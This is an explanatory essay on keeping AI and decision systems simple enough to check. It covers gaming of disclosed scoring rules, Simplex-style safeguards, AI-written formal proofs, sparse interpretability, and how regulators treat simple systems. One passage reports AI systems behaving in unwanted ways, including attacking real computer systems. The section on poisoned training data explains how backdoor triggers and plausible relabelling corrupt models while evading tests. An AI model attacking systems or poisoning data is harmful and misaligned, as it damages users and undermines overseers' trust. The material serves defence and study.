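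Björkegren and colleagues measured how much telling people a model's rule reduces its performance, in an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones and predicted facts about them, such as whether they had a high income. Some participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app predicted that they had a high income. Telling people the rule reduced the performance of ordinary models by 23% on average.

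The researchers had also paid people to change particular habits, which showed how hard each habit was to fake. For example, making more calls was easier than receiving more. They then built models that allowed for this, and disclosure reduced those models' performance by only about 8%. People found it harder to manipulate complicated features, such as how much the length of their calls varied, than simple ones, such as the average length, which counts against simple models.

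*Strategic Classification* (Hardt and colleagues, 2015) points out that secret rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Glenn Rodríguez did something similar when he compared other prisoners' COMPAS forms to find out how much question 19 mattered. Secrecy therefore benefits people with the time or money to investigate.

Keeping the rule secret can also lead to more mistakes. An organisation that knows how people will respond to a public rule can allow for it, such as by raising the pass mark, but it cannot easily predict how they will respond to rumours about a secret one. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, identify conditions under which hiding the rule increases the error. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for repeated decisions,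 where people guess the current rule from earlier ones. However, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, describes cases in which secrecy helps, and others in which an organisation can release just enough information for qualified people to pass.

Another response to gaming is to choose features that people can improve only through real changes in behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of an exam that leads students to study. Similarly, a lender that rewards people for paying their bills on time doesn't mind if they do so to get a loan. The Florida rule list is also hard to game, because defendants cannot change their age and can keep further offences off their record only by not being arrested for them.

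Björkegren and colleagues note that people can manipulate most behaviour with enough effort, so a model that uses only features people can't fake has to leave out useful information. People also can't improve their score through features they can't change, such as age. Even a sound feature is safe only if somebody checks the entry, because the officials who administer the rule may also learn it, as they did in Colombia.

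### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add or relabel training records can corrupt a model before anyone uses it. Berghoff and colleagues distinguish attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, which ordinary tests can reveal, from back doors that work only when a trigger is present, like the one in their traffic-sign example. For tabular data, they suggest using decision trees or rule lists, which people can inspect.

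*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) explains when a back door is possible. Suppose an attacker adds a rare character to some spam emails, labels them "not spam" and slips them into a filter's training data. If the filter has a weight for that character, training pushes the weight strongly towards "not spam". Ordinary emails never contain the character, so the filter works normally on them and testing on them doesn't reveal the back door. The attacker needs enough poisoned emails, but they can be a tiny share of the data.

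Manoj and Blum prove that the attack can succeed only if the model has spare capacity, meaning that it can learn the trigger and still classify normal cases correctly. A linear model can have plenty of spare capacity if it has more features than the normal data use, so linearity alone does not protect it. Keeping the model short helps more, because in a five-item scorecard the trigger would have to take up one of the lines, and a reader would see that a strange character earns points. However, the proof assumes that some model of the chosen kind can classify every normal case correctly, which is not true of noisy outcomes such as rearrest.

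Reading the model is much less useful when the attacker's change is plausible. Suppose the training data for a seizure score include 200 patients with an earlier seizure, of whom 80 had another in hospital. An attacker relabels 30 of those 80 as having had none. The recorded rate falls from 40% to 25%, which lowers the weight for an earlier seizure by about 0.7 if nothing else changes. If the correct weight was one point, it is now about 0.3, which rounds to zero and removes the item from the scorecard. The remaining lines all make sense, so a doctor would have to notice that an item is missing. If the attacker had instead moved an item from two points to one, even an expert would have little reason to object.

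Finding such tampering requires comparing the training records with their source. Berghoff and colleagues recommend documenting where the data came from and protecting it cryptographically against later changes. They add that even a trusted source may supply data that an attacker has already altered.

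## Using the idea on systems too complex to check whole

Driving through traffic, holding a conversation and searching for a mathematical proof all need models far too large to check by hand. Engineers can still try to keep one part of such a system small enough to check. They can put a simple safeguard around the model, have the model write something short that people use in its place, or train the model to have few internal connections.

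### A simple safeguard

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) describes the best-known safeguard of this kind. Sha, a computer scientist, questioned many engineers' belief that software becomes more robust if separate teams write different versions of it. To do so, Sha asked how a program's reliability depends on its complexity and on the resources available to develop it.

An invented example shows why resources matter. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides based on Sha's, gives the usual formula for the chance that a system runs for a time t without failing: e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate. Suppose the failure rate is proportional to a program's complexity and inversely proportional to the effort spent on it. If a team spends the whole budget on one complex program and λt is 0.1, the program has a 90% chance of running without failure. If three teams split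 the budget equally to build their own versions, λt is 0.3 for each, and each version has a 74% chance. Using the majority result raises the chance to only 83%, even if the programs fail independently. A program a tenth as complex, built with half the budget, has a λt of 0.02 and a 98% chance of running without failure.

The simple controller is more reliable but performs worse, so Sha's Simplex architecture keeps it as a backup while a complex controller normally runs the machine. Before each command from the complex controller takes effect, a small program checks whether the simple controller could still bring the machine to safety afterwards. If it could, the command goes through, even if it is a poor one. If not, the simple controller takes over. This reverses the deferral described earlier, in which a simple model decides most cases and a complex one handles the rest.

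Imagine a warehouse cart that a neural network steers. The simple controller does nothing but brake, which slows the cart by b = 2 metres per second every second. The small program checks the network's commands every T = 0.5 seconds. If the cart is moving at speed v, an obstacle is at distance d and the network asks for acceleration a, the program allows the command only if

d − (vT + ½aT²) ≥ (v + aT)² / 2b

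The left side is the distance that will remain at the next check, and the right side is the distance the cart will then need to stop. The table shows two checks in a row.

| | First check | Half a second later |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to obstacle | 5.00 m | 3.38 m |
| Speed | 3.0 m/s | 3.5 m/s |
| Network's command | Accelerate by 1 m/s² | Keep the same speed |
| Distance left after the command | 3.38 m | 1.63 m |
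| Distance needed to stop | 3.06 m | 3.06 m |
| Result | Allowed | Rejected, and the cart brakes |

The cart stops about 30 centimetres from the obstacle. It would stop in time whatever command the network gave, provided the obstacle stays still and the measurements are right. The cart starts from a standstill, so it can stop safely at first. After that, the program allows a command only if the cart could still stop safely after carrying it out. If not, the program brakes the cart while there is still room.

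An engineer can check this inequality on one sheet of paper and measure b with a few braking tests. Developers can then replace the network with a larger one without repeating the check. Testing the network alone would take much more work. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assured" when there are good reasons to believe it will cause harm very rarely, such as no more than once in a million uses. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, engineers would need about three million tests in a row without a failure, and would have to start again after every change to the network. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) instead recommends placing as little trust as possible in the AI and guarding it with less complex systems.

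The inequality is not enough on its own, because the braking program also has to work when the network fails. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, lists three conditions: faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the simple controller, the simple controller must run on time, and it must work despite every fault the designers have decided to plan for. The cart's braking program might have its own chip, for example, so that it still runs if the network's computer crashes.

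Sha's main practical example is the Boeing 777 airliner. Its normal flight software is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The backup uses control rules from the older Boeing 747, which engineers understand well after more than 25 years of use. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within conditions that the backup can handle. Neither program is a neural network, but the design doesn't depend on the kind of complex software used. *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy* describes a US Air Force programme that extended Simplex to highly complex autonomous aircraft, with several backup controllers and recovery actions. Engineers use similar safeguards in collision avoidance for aircraft and spacecraft, and in walking robots. Nuclear regulators also advise pairing AI with simpler technology.

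### What the safeguard has to measure

The cart's safeguard depends on measurements of distance, speed and braking strength. If the sensor had overstated the distance by half a metre at the second check, the cart would have hit the obstacle at about 0.9 metres per second, even though the program's calculations would have been correct. This is the same problem as a wrong entry on a scorecard, except that nobody has time to check the sensor's reading against a record.

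The machine itself can also change. If a wet floor reduces the cart's braking to 1.5 metres per second every second, the cart needs more than four metres to stop and would hit the obstacle at about 1.5 metres per second. In *RSimplex*, Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn that, for this reason, the original Simplex design may fail after physical damage. They propose a version that handles physical and software failures together.

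If obstacles can move, the engineers have to decide how much danger to plan for before the cart runs. If a person might step out from behind a shelf one metre ahead, the cart is safe only at speeds up to √(2 × 2 × 1) = 2 metres per second, even if it starts braking instantly. A limit that allows for this everywhere makes the cart slow, but with a higher limit it will sometimes hit someone. The engineers can't use the inequality to decide which limit is right.

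A rangefinder can measure the distance to a shelf, but a safeguard for a car may need to distinguish a pedestrian from a shadow. That takes a neural network, which makes the safeguard too complex to check manually, like the system it guards. Suppose a car's driving network makes a dangerous decision on one trip in 1,000, and the safeguard fails to stop one in 10,000 of these decisions. If the failures are independent, the car is in danger on one trip in ten million. But if both rely on the same camera network, and that network fails to detect a pedestrian on one trip in 1,000, the safeguard gives no protection on those trips.

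Bloomfield and Rushby treat this complexity as the central difficulty of guarding AI in the physical world. They suggest using different kinds of perception system, adding several layers of defence, and restricting each system to narrow operating conditions. These measures reduce how much people must trust any one network, but people still cannot check the networks by hand.

A simple safeguard can also cause accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby's list of failures from unexpected interactions includes the Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down. A faulty sensor had indicated that the nose was too high. MCAS followed a short rule, but someone who checked only the rule would have missed the danger of letting a single sensor trigger it.

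For many uses of AI, nobody can write down a limit. A painkiller pump can have a maximum dose per hour, but there is no comparable number for whether a chatbot's advice to a worried parent is sound.

### A short product that replaces the model

Some tasks are hard to do but easy to check. Sha's example is sorting a list. Engineers can verify bubble sort, a slow method that repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order, but they may be unable to verify a faster, more complicated program. They can still let the fast program sort the list, then check the order in one pass. For 1,000 items, this check takes 999 comparisons, while bubble sort may need about 500,000. If the fast program's result is late or wrong, bubble sort sorts the list instead.

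This arrangement works for any sorting method, including a person who sorts the list by hand. Crenshaw (2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, treats it as a general way to combine the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

A large language model can similarly write a small program or decision tree, which people then check and use without the model. MotherTree, described earlier, produces trees in this way. Suppose a charity has 10,000 grant applications and 12 conditions for a grant, such as an income below a certain level. If it asks a chatbot about each application, it gets 10,000 separate answers to check. It could instead ask the chatbot to write a 30-line program that tests the conditions, which a person can read in about 20 minutes at the pace Panko recommends for inspections. The program applies the same rules to every application, and the charity can recalculate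 any case.

This works only if the application form records all the information needed to test the conditions. If a project must "benefit the local community", no short program can test that, and the charity needs a person or a large model to read each application.

People also have to use the written program instead of the model that wrote it. An experiment shows how much harder it is to find even a small decision tree inside a model than to read one in a written program. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts. Each model followed a hidden decision tree one to four questions deep. AI agents saw ten of a model's decisions, then tried to predict others, sometimes with a tool that analyses the model's internal activity.

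When a model had learned to describe its true rule, asking it for a reason worked at least as well as any tool. When a model gave no explanation or a misleading one, the best tools improved the agents' accuracy by only three to five percentage points. Circuit tracing, which tries to map the steps inside a model, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues tested AI agents with few examples, so human experts with more time might do better. But each rule in the test was a tree that a person could have read on paper in a few minutes, and real models have far more complicated rules.

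### AI-written proofs

Mathematical proofs are the clearest example of something people can trust without understanding how a model found it. In a formal proof, every step must be an accepted assumption or follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. For example, if earlier lines state "A" and "if A then B", the next line may state "B". A program called a proof checker compares each step with these rules, and the result does not depend on why a mathematician or a neural network chose the step.

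The core of a proof checker can be a few thousand lines long. At Panko's pace, a team could inspect 5,000 lines in 50 hours and then use the same checker for every proof.

*So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) describes "a never-ending stream of new mathematical discoveries" that AI models began to produce in 2026. Many came with proofs that a checker such as Lean had accepted. Mathematicians may not know how a model found an argument, but that doesn't affect whether the theorem is true. Even if the model tried thousands of wrong arguments first, the checker would reject them.

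Software companies can use the same method. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) puts the length of the proofs at 180 million lines. A person reading 100 lines an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 900 years to read them.

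A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), describes the procedure:

1. The researchers started with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on a large number of automatically generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash.
2. Software converted each test into a formal statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure.
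3. Claude wrote a proof of the statement for a checker called Rocq. For a program with 18,000 machine instructions, the proof was about 600,000 lines long.

There are about 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs of that size, so testing them all is impossible. The attempts to write proofs also uncovered hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed. One was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text. Certain inputs could make the program write outside the memory reserved for them.

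### What people still have to read

A proof checker confirms that a proof matches its formal statement, but only a person can decide whether the statement expresses what they meant. In the sorting example, an engineer might ask for proof that a program's output is always in order, but forget to require that it contain the same items as the input. A program that deletes everything would then pass, because an empty list is in order. Sha's design avoids this by letting the unverified program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any.

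A statement can also look right but mean something else. Suppose a bank wants proof that no payment takes an account below zero, and someone writes "balance − payment ≥ 0" in Lean using the natural numbers, which are 0, 1, 2 and so on. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. The statement is then true of every payment, and a program that lets customers overspend would pass. A reader who didn't know how Lean defines subtraction would probably see nothing wrong.

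People therefore have to read several things besides the final statement:

- They need to read the definitions behind it, such as the one for subtraction.
- They need to look for extra assumptions, because a proof can establish almost anything if someone has assumed enough.
- For software, they have to confirm that the proof concerns the program that will actually run.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an engineer at Anthropic who had an AI model describe a piece of software in Lean and look for faults. After a couple of short prompts, the model produced 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, accept that the errors were real but note that a proof about such a description covers only the description, which may differ from the software. They conclude that the bottleneck is now stating what to prove rather than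 writing the proofs.

Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries avoid part of this problem because they concern the compiled machine code. However, OpenNET reports that this code was for RISC-V, a type of processor that most laptops don't use, and compiling the same library for another processor produces different machine code. The main property proved was also fairly weak, since a library that never misuses memory may still give wrong answers. For zlib, a compression program in the Linux operating system, Claude proved the stronger claim that the code follows its published standard. Somebody then has to confirm that the formal version of the standard matches the original.

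Famous theorems are easier in this respect because their statements are often short and mathematicians have spent decades agreeing on what they mean. A new program may need a long statement that only its developers have read.

Companies will be tempted to have AI models write and review these statements too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that as AI does more work, the time people have for checking it becomes the scarce resource. It warns that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because both may miss the same errors. The paper bases this on an economic model and doesn't measure how often it happens. A proof checker avoids this problem because it follows fixed rules, but an AI reviewer that reads "balance − payment ≥ 0" could easily make the same mistake as the AI that wrote it.

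### Training a network to have few connections

A model's output can replace the model only if the task ends in something short. Conversation requires the model itself, so some researchers have tried to make the model's internals simpler. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*.

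In an ordinary network, each neuron connects to thousands of others. Gao and colleagues removed most of these connections by setting their weights to zero. After every training step, their program kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. It started with a full network and gradually raised the share of zeros. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was left.

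They then looked for circuits, the parts of a network that do a particular job. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it with every other part frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

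One task is to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark that opened it, either single or double. The circuit has 12 nodes, which are neurons or channels that carry signals, and nine connections. It works like this:

1. An early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later layer uses the "any mark" signal to find the opening mark, and copies the other signal to the end of the text.
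3. If the copied signal is positive, the model writes a double mark. If it is negative, the model writes a single one.

A person can follow this circuit as easily as a rule list. Reading another circuit revealed an error. That circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, since the list may be inside another list. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets among ten pieces of text give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 for one bracket among ten. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to fail on long lists, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake, so reading the sparse model also revealed a fault in networks that people could not read.

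### What the simpler interior costs

Gao and colleagues explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took one researcher about a day. At that rate, a thousand equally simple behaviours would take one person more than four years. The parts of a circuit may also do other jobs. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections, and the task uses nine of them. In the bracket circuit, six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and components left out of the summary have another 1,217.

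Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to use. A model that would normally cost $1 million to train could therefore cost $100 million to $1 billion. In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but so far only up to a point. Gao and colleagues could not keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is fewer than even GPT-2 has. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey published a year later, lists the same limit and the same need for computing power.

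OpenAI's researchers conclude that people will probably never build the most capable models as sparse models. They hope to make readable models about as capable as GPT-3 and use them as guides to what happens inside larger ones. In an early experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with links that translate between the two. Changing the sparse model's signal for whether a quotation opened with a double or single mark made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single mark. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even the sparse models remain unexplained.

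### Whether the circuits match the model

A small circuit helps a checker only if the whole model works the same way. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication from February 2026, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but it also found readable circuits that misrepresent the model.

In one test, the model completes sentences such as "when Leo left, Mia urged", where the correct pronoun, "him", matches the gender of the first name. The examples used to find the circuit always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The search often found only the "opposite" rule, which fails when both names are male or both are female. The full model usually got those sentences right, so it cannot have been relying on that rule.

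The search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for the normal task of choosing "he" or "she". By switching off the right parts of a large network, the search can apparently produce behaviour that the network doesn't have. The replication usually switched parts off completely, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their average values, which may give more faithful but larger circuits. The replication's criticism applies to the search, so sparse training may or may not be promising. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) raises a similar concern about how researchers extract and compare circuits.

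Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by studying one weight at a time. They removed a weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had an AI model write short programs describing those places. To test the best description, they restored the weight only where the description applied, and separately only where it didn't. The description passed if the first recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and the second recovered no more than 25%. The table shows how many nonzero weights had a description that reliably passed on new text.

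| Model | Weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15.0% |
| Another sparse model, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of the same design, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but even in the best model, 85% of the remaining weights have no reliable description. The descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it does. An AI model wrote them because there were too many weights for people to examine.

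Researchers can also limit the number of neurons active at once, rather than the number of connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. For the sentence "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", a circuit of 11 neurons was enough to give the word "eat" 95% of its original probability. With those 11 removed, "eat" still had about a fifth of its original probability, so other parts of the model also contributed. In 15 further examples, the typical circuit had 12 neurons. Each of these circuits explains only one prediction, whereas the quotation circuit covers a whole type of task.

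### Anthropic's change of course

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now focuses more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Another is that AI systems have behaved in unwanted ways, including attacking real computer systems, and Anthropic urgently needs to find out why. Newer models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so reading what a model writes may reveal less about how it reached an answer.

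The team has had more success with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence. The tools have the same limitation as the explanations of black boxes that Rudin criticises, because the reader relies on another program to translate correctly.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. These decisions suggest that two of the best-placed groups don't expect to fully explain a leading model soon. They don't prove that full explanations are impossible, since both teams also wanted faster results. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

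### The three approaches on one task

Sha mentions hospital pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers by pressing a button. Suppose a hospital wants an AI model to choose the doses instead. The table shows what people could check under each approach.

| | Simple safeguard | Short product | Simpler interior |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people check | An hourly limit and the program that enforces it | A table of doses that the model has written | The circuits that the model uses to choose doses |
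| Who checks it | Engineers and a pharmacist, before the pump goes into use | A pharmacist, whenever the table changes | Specialist researchers, one circuit at a time |
| Errors that can remain | Harmful doses below the limit, and faults in measuring what the pump delivers | Plausible but wrong doses, and patients whose condition the table doesn't cover | Faults outside the circuits, and circuits that misrepresent the model |

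The safeguard protects against the worst outcome, an overdose, even if the model is badly wrong. It does nothing for a patient who gets too little pain relief, or for a frail patient who needs a much lower limit. The dose table lets the pharmacist review every dose in advance, but the model can no longer respond to changes the table leaves out, such as slower breathing. Reading the model's interior would let the model keep all its abilities, but today's methods work only on models far weaker than those the hospital would want to use.

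The hospital could use the dose table and also keep the hourly limit. If the table listed 10 milligrams instead of 1 and the pharmacist missed the error, a limit of 6 milligrams would still stop the pump.

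## How safety rules treat simple systems

Regulators must decide how much evidence to demand for a simple device, such as the pump's hourly limit, and how much for a complicated model. Rules for nuclear power, aviation, medicine, banking and AI in general all treat some simple systems more leniently, but they differ on which ones.

| Field | What qualifies | What it gains |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power (US) | A digital system that engineers can test in every possible situation | No further analysis of shared design defects |
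| Aviation (US) | A chip with few, simple and independent functions | Much less paperwork |
| Medicine (US) | Software whose advice a clinician can independently review | Exemption from the rules for medical devices |
| Banking (US) | Simple arithmetic, and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them | Exemption from guidance on model risk |
| European Union | Basic data processing and some other traditional software | Exemption from the AI Act |

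None of these definitions depends on whether a person can follow the whole calculation. All five come from non-binding guidance, although the medical and European documents interpret binding laws.

### Nuclear power: testing every case

A nuclear plant duplicates its safety equipment in case some of it breaks down. Suppose four identical channels monitor a reactor, any two can shut it down, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that three or more fail together is about 1 in 250 million. But if all four run the same defective software, one unusual reading could disable them all.

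The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this a common-cause failure. Its *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) sets out how NRC staff should judge a plant's defences against such failures. It warns that developers can miss a shared defect despite normal testing, because few digital systems are simple enough to test fully.

A company that wants to install a digital safety system can address the risk of a common-cause failure in several ways. It can build part of the system with different technology, provide another way to do the same job, or show that the plant would withstand the failure. If the design is "simple enough", the company can instead use testing to rule out defects that could cause the failure. Reviewers then no longer consider that failure, so the company may not need a second, different system as a backup.

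The tests have to cover:

- every possible combination of inputs, and every possible sequence of them
- for continuous measurements such as pressure, every combination across the whole working range, as well as readings above and below it
- every path through the program's logic
- every change of state between the system's modes of operation

Testers must compare every output with a result they set in advance, and the system they test must match the one the plant will install. They can skip an unused input if the system can force it into a safe state.

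A device that receives yes-or-no signals from four channels has only 16 input combinations. The number grows much faster when the inputs are sensor readings. The table assumes that each sensor reports one of 4,096 levels and that engineers can run 1,000 tests a second.

| Sensors | Combinations | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 4 seconds |
| 2 | 16.8 million | 4.7 hours |
| 3 | 68.7 billion | 2.2 years |
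| 4 | 281 trillion | 8,900 years |

Memory increases the number of possible inputs, as extra sensors do. A device that shuts down the reactor after three high readings in a row has to remember earlier readings. Even with one sensor, there are 68.7 billion possible sequences of three readings, and the NRC sets no maximum length for a sequence.

Engineers might avoid this problem by looking at what the device stores. Suppose it stores only the number of high readings in a row, from zero to three. There are then 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 combinations of a stored number and a new reading, which take 16 seconds to test. If each combination produces the right output and the right new number, every longer sequence of readings must also produce the right outputs. But somebody has to read the design to confirm that the device stores nothing else. NRC reviewers judge testing methods case by case, so the company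 would have to persuade them that this argument is sound.

The NRC sets no numerical limit for "simple enough", and its criteria don't include the number of weights in a model. A neural network with ten yes-or-no inputs and no memory has 1,024 possible inputs, the same number as a scorecard with ten yes-or-no items. Engineers could test every one, even if nobody could follow the network's calculation. But exhaustive testing shows only that a system does what its designers specified. If the designers of a reactor shutdown device set the shutdown pressure too high, the device could pass every test and still shut down the reactor too late.

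### Pairing AI with simpler equipment

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (the CNSC, ONR and NRC), recommends technology that is as simple as possible, so that engineers can understand how it might fail. The regulators describe the paper as neither requirements nor guidance. They suggest that in many cases it may be effective to pair AI with the simplest possible technology, to stop unknown failures from causing harm. This is the same idea as Sha's simple safeguard. The regulators add that AI may be the wrong choice where it would complicate an otherwise straightforward system.

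How much protection an AI system needs depends on how serious a failure would be and how independently the system acts. If AI helps to design safety equipment, people have time to check its output before anyone uses it. If it controls a reactor, they may not have time, so either the AI has to work correctly or more robust equipment has to limit the damage. The regulators think it would be very hard to justify using AI where a failure could have extreme consequences. They are less concerned about a robot that handles hazardous material in a sealed box, because the reduction in workers' radiation dose may far outweigh the risk that the robot damages the box.

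One of their examples shows how AI can make a failed reactor shutdown more likely without affecting the shutdown equipment. An AI system studies maintenance records and recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine. The turbine then stops unexpectedly more often, and the reactor has to shut down each time. If the shutdown equipment fails once in 100,000 uses, going from one shutdown a year to three raises the yearly risk of a failed shutdown from 1 in 100,000 to about 3 in 100,000. An engineer who checked only the shutdown equipment would miss this increase.

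### Aviation: simple and complex chips

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies custom-made and programmable aircraft chips as simple or complex. Its *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (AC 20-152A, 2022) counts a chip as simple only if a thorough combination of tests and analyses can show that it works correctly in all foreseeable conditions. This is less demanding than the NRC's criterion because analysis can replace some of the testing.

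To classify a chip, a company considers how many functions and connections the chip has, how simple they are and whether the chip's parts work independently. The company also counts the clocks and state machines, which are circuits that move between a fixed set of states. The FAA sets no numerical limits and lets companies propose other criteria, but a company that calls a chip simple has to justify this in writing.

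Independence matters because interactions multiply the number of cases. If a chip has five independent state machines with ten states each, engineers can check the 50 states separately. If the machines affect one another, there are 100,000 combinations of states. The FAA therefore warns that a device made entirely of simple items may itself be complex. The same caution applies to Berghoff and colleagues' proposal to divide an AI system into small modules that people can check.

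The maker of a simple chip has to define its functions, verify them completely, track versions and problems, and check that the finished chips match the design. The maker of a complex chip has to follow the whole industry standard, DO-254, and the FAA's additional objectives. This includes confirming that every requirement is correct and complete. For the two most critical levels of equipment, the people who confirm this must be independent of the developers.

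According to the FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Electronic Hardware Design Assurance* (AC 00-72, 2022), whether a chip counts as "simple" depends on what is in its design, regardless of how the company verifies it. This addresses a loophole in the standard's definition, under which a company could have argued that a complicated chip became simple once a program had verified its behaviour in every case.

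The FAA doesn't explain this choice further, but one good reason is that the requirements behind a proof may be wrong. If companies could reclassify a complicated chip as simple by proving it correct, they could skip the separate check of its requirements. A mistake in the requirements would be harder to catch, because the proof would make the chip look safe. By the same reasoning, the properties that Katz and colleagues proved would not make the ACAS Xu networks simple.

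A chip that the FAA classes as simple can still be far beyond what a person could check by hand. AC 00-72 gives examples of off-the-shelf processors, which have their own FAA criteria. The FAA classes one single-core processor as simple because its several connections interact with the core but not with each other. It classes another single-core processor as complex because its connections interact with each other and can share resources in changing ways. The simple examples include a 32-bit microcontroller. Testing every pair of 32-bit numbers it could add would take 585 years at a billion tests a second, so the chip would not pass the NRC's exhaustive test either.

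### Medicine: advice that a clinician can review

Software that helps diagnose or treat patients in the US can count as a medical device, which may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before anyone can sell it. A law passed in 2016 exempts some of this software if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns such as the trace of a heartbeat.
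2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and treatment guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to health professionals, not patients, and does not replace their judgement.
4. It is meant to let those professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA interprets the fourth condition loosely, although it sounds close to a requirement for a model that people can check. The agency's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in late January to replace a version from earlier that month, recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how they developed it, what data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing or unexpected information about the patient. The FDA asks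 for this explanation "regardless of the complexity of the software", even if the method is a trade secret.

A doctor could use such an explanation to judge whether a model had been tested on similar patients, but might have no way to recalculate its answer. The description of the method can be a summary that mentions, for example, expert opinion, statistical modelling or AI, so a large model can qualify in principle. Qualifying may be harder in practice, since the FDA also says doctors benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the particular patient.

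A small model can also fail to qualify. The 2HELPS2B score has six items, but software that measured the brain's electrical patterns itself would fail the first condition. Software that used the same points and risk table, but only added up points from a neurologist's written findings, would probably meet it, because the FDA treats a heart recording that a professional has already interpreted as ordinary medical information.

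Time pressure can also disqualify a simple program. The FDA does not think software for critical, urgent decisions can meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the advice. One FDA example is a program that predicts future heart problems from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The program fails the third condition because it gives only one specific answer, but the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules in this case because it considers only one answer clinically appropriate. If the same program predicted heart problems in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it as a device.

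Early warning scores would probably fail for the same reason if software calculated them, even though hospital staff often miscalculate them on paper. The FDA's rule doesn't prohibit such software, but the developer would have to follow device rules that don't apply to paper charts.

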